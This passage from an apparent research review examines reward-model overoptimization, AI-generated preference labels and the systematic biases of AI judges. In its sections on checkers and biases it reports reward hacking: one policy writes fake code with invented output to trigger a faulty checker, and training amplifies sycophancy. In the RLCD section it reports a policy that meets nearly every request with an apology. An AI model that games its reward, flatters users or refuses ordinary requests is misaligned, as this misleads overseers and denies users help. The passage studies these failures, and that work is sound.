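The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the developer can at best pick the highest scorer among about 2pM. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The part with K comes from the limit on how much a policy can favour rare, high-scoring responses while staying close to its starting point. The smaller of the two parts is the overall limit. The same limit applies when the labels are noisy, and Aouad and colleagues constructed cases that reach it to within a constant factor.

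They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 comparisons on a thousand prompts. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and, for each reward model, found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score.

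For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in log M, 80.3 percent for one in √M, and 57.1 percent for a straight line. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). With the two larger models and clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than any alternative, but both forms imply that the peak grows very slowly with M.

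The next table extrapolates the √(log M) curve beyond the experiment's range. It counts the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons as 100 percent and assumes each label costs one cent, slightly more than Lambert's estimate for a model such as GPT-4o.

| Comparisons | Cost of labels | Improvement over 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $30 | 29% |
| 30,000 | $300 | 67% |
| 300,000 | $3,000 | 100% |
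| 3 million | $30,000 | 130% |
| 30 million | $300,000 | 159% |
| 1.2 billion | $12 million | 200% |

With labels from a model, the first few rows cost almost nothing, but repeating the improvement from the first $3,000 would cost a developer $12 million. Extra labels also justify only a little more optimization. The KL divergence worth using grows with log M, so ten times as many labels raise it by 2.3, which in best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many responses.

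These figures are optimistic for a developer who wants to please people. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model's scores to locate each peak, but a developer who sees only the second model's scores cannot tell where the peak is. The gains are also measured in gold score. If people's scores have a variance of 1 and the labelling model's error has a variance of 0.5, as in the earlier two-layer example, people value each unit of gold gain at only two thirds of a unit, however many labels the developer buys. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policies that are actually trained to future work.

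### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

If the score fails because the policy has moved to unfamiliar responses, a developer can label some of those responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and that α and β stay the same. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

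R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Retraining does not change the part of the loss contained in α, which Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise in the score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop for four rounds. In each round, the current policy responded to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences labelled the responses. The team trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but most variants improved little after the third, and all of them still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting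 level once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence.

Two choices made a large difference. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did better than those trained on only the newest labels or on a sample of fixed size. Restarting from the original policy each round was also safer than continuing from the latest one. Policies carried over between rounds seldom recovered from early overoptimization, because their responses had become too uniform for further training to improve.

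The gold model supplied new labels in every round, so the loop kept returning to the standard by which the team measured it. In practice, a developer whose labelling model plays that part can bring the policy closer to the labelling model, but the loop contains nothing that would correct the labelling model's own errors. (Loops without fresh labels from the reference judge behave differently again.)

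### Errors that do no harm

Some mistakes in the score have little effect on training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to what they do to policy gradient training, the family of methods that reinforcement learning for language models normally uses. In the simplest case they study, the policy gives each response y a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training the logit changes at the rate

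π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score. Two kinds of benign error follow. If a response scores below the average, training pushes it down, and it usually makes little difference whether its score is slightly or wildly wrong. If a response is very improbable, the factor π(y) makes its influence negligible.

Errors in a reward model can help training when they lower the scores of mediocre responses. Suppose a policy gives an excellent response a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one 0.30, and bad responses the remaining 0.69. Their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The logit of the mediocre response then grows at a rate of 0.37 and that of the excellent one at 0.014, and the policy soon produces almost only mediocre responses. If a faulty reward model instead scores the mediocre response at −1,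 the average drops to −0.98, the excellent response's logit grows at a rate of 0.020, and the mediocre one's shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the correct scores can take arbitrarily longer to reach the excellent response than one trained on the faulty scores.

The same mechanism makes partial credit risky, which matters for judges that use rubrics. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts with two formatting instructions each. When one instruction was much easier for the model, giving half the reward for following just one sometimes taught it only the easier instruction. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both.

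The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact calculations of the average. To test the idea on real language models, the team trained four of them against 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. They adjusted the usual agreement rate to ignore errors on responses with below-average scores. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, agreement on a fixed set of pairs predicted only weakly how good the resulting policy would be. The effect of an error also depends on which responses the policy already tends to give.

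### Overoptimization against real people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the rise and fall also occurs when people supply the labels and judge the results. Sixteen crowdworkers compared responses to about 10,000 instructions. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it to optimize policies built on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. Crowdworkers then compared the policies' responses with those of an OpenAI model. As the learned score rose, the policies won more often up to a point and then less often, so overoptimization is not an artefact of gold models.

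The team then replaced the crowdworkers with models, both as labellers and as judges. One version used a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66 percent). The other used a pool of 13 annotators, made from three OpenAI models with different prompts, and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. The noisy pool reproduced the rise and fall in win rates. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept climbing, and best-of-1,024 appeared far better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the results with people.

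Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels partly cause overoptimization because they make the reward model worse. They measured inconsistency as the rate at which one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.1 for GPT-4. They also found that randomly reversing labels seemed enough to cause some overoptimization, and that the effect was strongest when they also used all 13 annotators.

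But noise cannot be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues saw strong overoptimization with labels that contained no random noise. The size of the reward models may account for the difference. Dubois and colleagues built theirs on the 7-billion-parameter policy, while Gao and colleagues used reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, and larger reward models can be optimized further before true quality falls. Best-of-1,024 also corresponds to a KL divergence of only 5.9, so the GPT-4 curve might have turned down with more optimization.

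A more basic limitation of the curve is that GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so differences between its preferences and people's could not lower the win rate. To measure those differences, the team had people judge a policy trained on GPT-4's labels.

| Policy | Share of comparisons won, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 with human labels | 51% |
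| Reinforcement learning on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. Training on the noisy pool's labels most closely followed the course of training on human labels, but the resulting policy was no better than the starting one. Consistent labels are therefore better for training a policy, but simulating human labelling requires the noise. The GPT-4 result was measured early in training, after 30 steps, so it does not show whether people would have seen a decline later.

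### How far ensembles help

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels from a gold model, using different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

Suppose the magnesium answer gets scores of 1.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the lowest is 0.1. The variance is 0.43, and subtracting half of it from the average as a penalty gives 0.29. The single high score loses most of its influence. But if all five models give the answer 0.8, every method returns 0.8, whether or not the answer deserves it.

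The two cautious methods removed overoptimization, as measured by the gold model, from best-of-n up to n = 12,500, even when the team reversed a quarter of the labels. Simple averaging still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the final policy. Running several reward models takes more computation, but developers may not need complete copies. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three separate output layers reached gold scores similar to those of a full ensemble of three.

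Results with human labels are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences for summaries and for helpful dialogue. They varied the random seed for the final training stage and for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time. Ensembles worked better when their members had this variety. On summaries, a larger reward model scored the best-of-n output above the starting policy's in 90 percent of cases when an ensemble with varied pretraining chose the output, 87.3 percent when the ensemble varied only in the final stage, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model chose it.

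Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some errors. In the human preference data for dialogue, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, but in a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise. Measured overoptimization was also greater when the judge was a prompted PaLM 2 model than when it was the larger reward model, which, unlike the PaLM 2 model, had been trained on the same preference data.

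Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a proof consistent with both sets of results. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would result from training on the average of all the reward models the same procedure could produce. That average keeps any errors the reward models share. When a single labelling model has supplied all the labels, the shared errors tend to include its systematic errors.

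## Experiments that compare human labels with AI labels

To measure the first gap, a researcher has to train one policy on human labels and another on a model's labels, then ask people which gives better responses. Lee and colleagues did this for three tasks in 2023. An experiment in which a gold model stands in for people cannot measure this gap.

### Three tasks judged by people

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Each came with a dataset of human choices between pairs of responses, and the largest PaLM 2 model relabelled the same pairs. One reward model learned from the human choices and another from the AI labels. Each was then used to train a policy, starting from the same small PaLM 2 model, which had no preference training. Evaluators ranked the responses for summaries and helpful dialogue, with three people judging each set. For harmless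 dialogue, they marked each response as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank.

| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling model's agreement with people | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Agreement with people, reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Agreement with people, reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
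| Result for the RLHF policy | beat baseline 73% of the time | beat baseline 64% of the time | 76% harmless |
| Result for the RLAIF policy | beat baseline 71% of the time | beat baseline 63% of the time | 88% harmless |

The baseline's responses were harmless 64 percent of the time. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the RLAIF policy 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The RLAIF policy's lead on harmlessness was significant.

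Both policies learned, in part, to write more. Their summaries averaged 164 characters (RLAIF) and 161 (RLHF), compared with 132 for the baseline. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates on summaries fell to 59 percent (RLAIF) and 61 percent (RLHF), so more than half of each policy's lead disappeared. In helpful dialogue, both had an adjusted win rate of 61 percent.

The result for harmless dialogue has a different weakness. The harmless rate does not measure whether a response is useful, so a policy that refused every request would score 100 percent.

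An AI judge also helped select the policy based on human labels. To choose the final version of each policy, the team took four candidates with high rewards, had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read roughly a dozen examples. This may have made the two policies more alike than their labels alone would have.

Other experiments have not always found AI labels to work as well as human labels. In the AlpacaFarm study by Dubois and colleagues, where people also judged the results, GPT-4's labels gave only about half the improvement that human labels did.

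### How policies can tie when the labels differ

An agreement rate of 78 percent sounds low until it is set beside the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose that everyone's score for a response combines a shared human standard with personal taste, and that all these quantities are normally distributed. If two judges' scores have correlation ρ, the judges prefer the same response in a share of pairs equal to

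1 − arccos(ρ)/π

Annotators agree with each other on about 75 percent of the summary pairs. At that rate, two annotators' scores have a correlation of 0.71, and each annotator's score has a correlation of √0.71, or 0.84, with the shared standard. The labelling model's 78 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.77 with a single annotator. Its correlation with the shared standard is therefore 0.77/0.84, or 0.92.

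A policy trained on the labelling model's score would then achieve 92 percent of the gain from training on the shared standard. That would lower a win rate of 73 percent to 71 percent, which matches what Lee and colleagues found. The exact match is partly luck, because the 78 percent comes from high-confidence pairs, on which annotators probably agree more than 75 percent of the time. But the calculation shows that two sets of labels can disagree often and still produce policies whose difference is too small to detect with a few hundred comparisons.

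It also matters which pairs the disagreements fall on. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a labelling model with only 125 million parameters on half of a dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. It then labelled the other half, where its labels matched the human ones on just 60.6 percent of pairs. A separate gold reward model scored the responses in those pairs. Where the labels matched, the chosen response scored 2.27 points higher on average than the rejected one. Where they differed, the response that people had chosen scored only 0.36 points higher. The average advantage of the chosen response was therefore

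human labels: 0.606 · 2.27 + 0.394 · 0.36 = 1.52

model labels: 0.606 · 2.27 − 0.394 · 0.36 = 1.23

The small model's labels disagreed with human labels on two in five pairs, but kept 81 percent of the difference in quality that the gold model measured. Most disagreements were over responses of similar quality, and in 44 percent of the disagreements the gold model scored the small model's choice higher than the human annotator's.

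Tao and Li then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters reached a gold score of 4.84 with the small model's labels, 4.63 with human labels and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4. Three larger policies from the same family also scored slightly higher with the small model's labels than with human labels.

They then trained a policy only on the pairs where the small model had contradicted people. It still scored 4.01, 1.79 points above the untrained model, but this does not mean that reversed preferences are nearly as good as correct ones. Before DPO, the team fine-tuned each policy on the responses its labels favoured, and fine-tuning on almost any competent dialogue would improve a model with no previous dialogue training. The two responses in these pairs were also close in quality, which limits the harm from choosing the wrong one.

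The gold model scored these policies, and GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts and rated them about equal, but no person judged them. The experiment shows that labels can differ widely from human ones without much effect on a third model's evaluation. This is weaker evidence than the tie that human evaluators found.

### Removing one layer

Direct-RLAIF, in which the judge scores the policy's responses during training, can test what is lost when a separate reward model learns from the judge's labels. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to judge summaries in two ways. In one run it labelled pairs, and a reward model of the same size learned from the labels. In the other it rated each summary itself.

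| Comparison on summaries | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size RLAIF against the baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct-RLAIF against the baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct-RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

People preferred the policy with one fewer layer. If the two policies had differed only because the reward model copied the judge's preferences imperfectly, the 60 percent would measure the effect of the second gap. Lee and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the reward model goes stale as the policy changes. Periodically retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses would fix staleness while keeping the extra layer, so a run that did this could separate the two explanations.

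Some of direct-RLAIF's advantage could also come from giving a weak judge an easier task. To make labels, the judge compared two summaries, and this smallest model had a strong position bias. To give a direct score, it read one summary at a time, so order could not influence it. Training a reward model on the judge's ratings instead of its comparisons would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

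Whatever the cause, removing the reward model does not narrow the first gap, because a policy trained directly on a judge's ratings still inherits the judge's errors about what people prefer.

### Better preferences or a better teacher

In the main experiment, the labelling model was much larger than the policy. The policy may have improved because it learned preferences, or because any training data from a more capable model would have helped. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) separated these possibilities by distinguishing three roles: a teacher that writes example answers, a critic that labels pairs of responses, and an evaluator that scores the finished policy.

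Many open models of the time had learned first from answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. The team reproduced this with several open models, fine-tuning each on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts and then using DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the second step usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points.

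They then skipped the preference labels and fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4's own answers to the prompts. This simpler method matched or beat the full procedure for every model they tried. When GPT-4 was both the teacher, which wrote the answers, and the critic, which labelled the preferences, preference training added little or no benefit. They saw the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. Most of the improvement that researchers had credited to AI feedback thus came from the difference in quality between teacher and critic.

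A small simulation suggests why. It had 100 possible actions, a teacher whose actions ranked around the 80th percentile, and a student whose actions ranked around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than learning from perfectly labelled pairs of the student's own actions, because those pairs contained almost no good actions to reinforce. Preference training could still do better if the student sometimes produced actions better than the teacher's usual ones.

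This criticism only partly applies to Lee and colleagues' results. They did not compare RLAIF with fine-tuning on the largest model's own summaries, so the 71 percent win rate may include this effect. But two of their other experiments used no stronger critic. Same-size RLAIF won 68 percent of comparisons with the baseline. In helpful dialogue, direct-RLAIF used the starting policy itself as the judge, and the trained policy still beat the baseline 66 percent of the time. A model can apparently recognise better answers than it usually gives, and training on that judgment improves it.

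Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that human preference labels are unnecessary. People hired to write thousands of example answers may write short or careless ones, yet still prefer detailed answers when they compare two. The answers people prefer can therefore be better than the ones they write as demonstrations, whereas GPT-4 can easily write answers of the quality it prefers.

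### Agreement below chance

A policy may do well with labels that match people on 60 percent of pairs, but *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement below 50 percent for reward models trained on AI labels. The paper develops a method that generates one reply from a prompt asking for a harmless answer and another from a prompt asking for a harmful one, then labels the first as better. For comparison, it also rebuilds the RLAIF procedure from Constitutional AI with LLaMA models as judges. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, the reward model trained on labels from the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 35.6 percent of the time. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, agreement was 45.7 percent.

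Yang and colleagues describe the RLAIF policy trained with the larger judge as reasonably good at avoiding harmful replies and the one trained with the smaller judge as poor. They did not have people compare either policy with the untrained model, but their other comparisons allow a rough estimate. Annotators rated 200 pairs of replies on a scale from 1 to 8. With the larger judge, the new method led the untrained model by 2.2 points and the RLAIF policy by 0.4. If such leads can be subtracted, the RLAIF policy was about 1.8 points better than the untrained model. With the smaller judge, the new method led the untrained model by 1.9 points and the RLAIF policy by 2.2, which puts the RLAIF policy about 0.4 points below the untrained model.

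So a policy probably did improve even though its reward model agreed with human labels less often than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low agreement. Some of the judge's instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. A small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the worse one. The human labels may also contain errors. Conflicting instructions and labeling errors would lower the agreement rate without making the policy much worse, while a misread question would damage both, which fits the failure of the smaller judge.

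When the team showed the 30-billion-parameter judge worked examples, the reward model's agreement rose to 57.0 percent. But the examples dealt only with harmlessness, and the policy learned to answer nearly everything with an apology and an offer to ask questions, a problem that a harmless rate would not have revealed. It gave that reply even to a user who had only mentioned taking a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

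Experiments outside language show that the outcome can also depend on when researchers measure it. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips, and the majority choice became the label. The synthetic labeller chose the clip with the higher total reward under a hand-written reward function. In the first round, the people and the synthetic labeller labelled the same clips.

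| Task | Labels that matched | Score after one round, human labels | Score after one round, synthetic labels | Score after the last round, human labels | Score after the last round, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A score of 1 means a policy performed as well as one trained directly on the hand-written reward. Running had the fewest matching labels and the smallest difference in results after one round, so the labels did not have to be similar for the policies to perform similarly. Human labels gave better results at first, possibly because people could call a pair a tie when both clips showed aimless movement, whereas the synthetic labeller never recorded ties. For most of training, policies trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels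 performed almost identically. They diverged only after the tenth and last round of labels, when the walker's movements were already close to the goal and people found it harder to guide further improvement.

### Judging research proposals

Most adults can judge summaries and everyday dialogue, and larger labelling models did better on both. Agreement on summaries rose from 62.7 percent for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 73.8 and 78.0 percent for the next two sizes. Current models are far more capable, but a 2026 test on a harder task suggests that the first gap has not come close to closing.

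*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

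Before discussion, a preference taken from one researcher's scores matched those of colleagues 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments that the researcher called strongly confident. The team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77 percent of the time.

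The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of pairs, and others scored as low as 41 percent. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite ranking among the best models on other benchmarks, so general ability was a poor predictor of agreement with the labels.

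Baig and colleagues report that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60 percent come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Those 18 pairs most resemble preference labelling for training, which compares responses to the same prompt, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion.

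An agreement rate of 60 percent means something different here than it did for the tiny labelling model that Tao and Li used, because their human labels included many near-ties, while the TASTE labels cover pairs on which researchers mostly agree. With 77 percent agreement between researchers and 60 percent for the model, the calculation used above for summaries gives a correlation of about 0.36 between the model's score and the researchers' shared standard. A policy trained on the model's labels would achieve roughly a third of the available gain, compared with 92 percent for summaries. The margin of error runs from none of the gain to about two thirds of it. The gain here is an estimate, because nobody has yet trained a policy on such labels and had researchers judge it.

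Models may also share preferences that researchers lack. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a project's goal and current results and asked them to choose what to do next. They compared these choices with the future work that the project's human authors had proposed, without assuming that the authors were right. When the models chose differently from the authors, they often favoured scaling up or generalising the existing work, and the differences mostly persisted when the wording changed. Different models shared some of these differences, so checking one model's choices against another's would not necessarily reveal a bias.

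### When the labelling model also scores the result

Many studies use an AI judge to score the finished policy because human evaluation is slow. If the same model supplied the training labels, the evaluation is circular, because it measures how well the policy learned to satisfy that model. When the model has a preference that people don't share, training rewards the policy for satisfying it, and the evaluation then gives the policy a higher score for the same behavior.

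The size of the distortion depends on the correlation, ρ, between the labelling model's score and human value. Suppose that two policies receive equally strong training, one on the model's score and the other on human value. The results below are scaled so that training and testing on the same standard gives a gain of 1.

| | Gain as the labelling model scores it | Gain as people score it |
|---|---|---|
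| Policy trained on AI labels | 1 | ρ |
| Policy trained on human labels | ρ | 1 |

Each standard favours the policy trained on it by 1 − ρ. For summaries, where ρ was about 0.92, this advantage is about 0.08, so a circular evaluation would be only slightly misleading. For research proposals, where ρ was about 0.36, it is about 0.64. Circular evaluation is therefore least reliable on difficult tasks, where human evaluation also costs most.

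This affects how strong the evidence from each experiment is. People judged the policies from Lee and colleagues, which gave human labels the advantage, so the tie is good evidence for AI labels on those tasks. In the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, the hand-written reward function both supplied the synthetic labels and scored the walkers, so part of the synthetic labels' late lead may reflect that function's definition of walking. The policy trained on human labels ran instead of walking, with both feet leaving the ground, and the people who compared the clips had evidently accepted this.

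Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model, with the same prompt, as both critic and evaluator. This circularity should have favoured preference training, which makes its failure to beat simple imitation more convincing. The design cannot show whether people would have agreed with the evaluator. Imitation may also have had an advantage, because AI evaluators tend to favour text from related models and the imitating policies had learned to write like the evaluator.

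Using a different model as the evaluator helps only if its errors differ from the labelling model's. Yang and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare story outlines from their own method with outlines from RLAIF. They used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to create the training data for both methods. People slightly preferred the new method, giving it an average rating of 4.76 against 4.24 for RLAIF, but GPT-4 preferred the RLAIF outlines 64 percent of the time. Although GPT-4 had supplied none of the training labels, relying on it alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

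## Systematic biases in AI judgments and how training spreads them

A model trained on another model's labels can average out the random mistakes in them, but it learns the consistent ones. Many of the consistent mistakes concern style, such as a response's length, layout or tone. Researchers have traced some of these biases to slight imbalances in human data.

### From a slight imbalance to a habit

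*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five surface features: length (words that add nothing), structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Ordinary responses differ in several ways at once, so the team built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites because comparing the first with the original would have mixed the effect of the feature with everything else that rewriting changes.

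For each feature, people judged 100 pairs. Each pair received three judgments, and the majority counted as the human choice. Four reward models judging the same pairs disagreed with the human choice 39.4 percent of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. Three prompted judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the model favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

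All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one response had a list, that response was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

The jargon figure is close to an even split, but training can enlarge the imbalance. A reward model that learned only this imbalance would score a response with jargon 0.18 higher, since σ(0.18) ≈ 0.544. If the developer then used that model to label new pairs, it would choose the version with jargon in every pair that was otherwise equal, turning a 54 to 46 split into 100 to 0 unless the developer recorded probabilities instead of winners.

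Suppose the developer does record probabilities, and the second reward model learns the same difference of 0.18. Training the policy still amplifies this difference, because the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ). With λ = 0.1, responses with jargon become 5.8 times as likely relative to the rest. If 10 percent of responses had jargon at the start, 39 percent would have it after training, or 79 percent with λ = 0.05. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of jump in the use of lists.

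*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same chain for sycophancy, under the idealised assumptions of unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. It traces the problem to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure of reward modelling. If that is right, a more accurate reward model would reproduce the sycophancy more faithfully.

The correlations alone don't prove that the imbalance in the data caused the reward models' preferences, some of which may come from pretraining. People also liked jargon less in the counterfactual pairs than in the original data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because a feature is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers.

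### Why consistency matters more than frequency

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were random scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench. It still scored 72.2 percent when three quarters were random, but only 53.2 percent, close to chance, when all were. Shifting the ratings systematically also did little harm. An error distorts what a model learns only if it favours some recognisable kind of response.

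The contrast is sharper when a policy trains on rewards that contain the errors. The clearest experiments use tasks such as arithmetic, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the program reverses 40 percent of its verdicts at random. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so the policy still learns to prefer correct answers, but the signal is weaker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a similar case in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when the rewards were reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors.

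Suppose the checker is right about everything except responses that contain a certain word, which it always accepts. If the word is rare, the error rate starts out tiny, but the policy can raise it by using the word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this experiment on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3 percent. When the trigger word was "python", the policy learned to write fake computer code with an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a correct checker. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

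The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Performance collapsed when the checker accepted them on only one side of the correct answer, but merely leveled off when it accepted them on both sides, even though the error rate was then strictly higher.

Not every systematic error does such damage. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy learned to avoid that format and later reached nearly the same accuracy. Gupta and Joshi also describe systematic errors that a policy cannot learn to trigger, which tend to have limited effects. Random noise can also be harmful, and one Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed. These experiments used all-or-nothing rewards, whereas preference scores are graded, so they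 are only an analogy for training on AI labels. But a policy can easily produce long answers, flattery and tidy formatting, so these are the kind of trigger that was dangerous in the experiments.

### How large the biases are

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) catalogued 12 biases of AI judges and introduced an automated way to test for them. A program adds an irrelevant cue, such as an invented citation, to a pair of responses, and the researchers count how often the judge's verdict changes.

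Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, applied a version of this method to 18 judges and reward models in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They took human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and gave the worse response an advantage that should not affect the verdict. They then measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. This separates bias from plain error because it excludes pairs the judge got wrong before the change.

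| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 41.2% | 11.2% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| Citation or authority | 28.2% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7% | 26.9% | 8.1% | 13.7% |
| Claim that most people prefer it | 43.6% | 21.7% | 19.5% | not applicable |
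| First position | 52.8% | 45.8% | 9.6% | not applicable |

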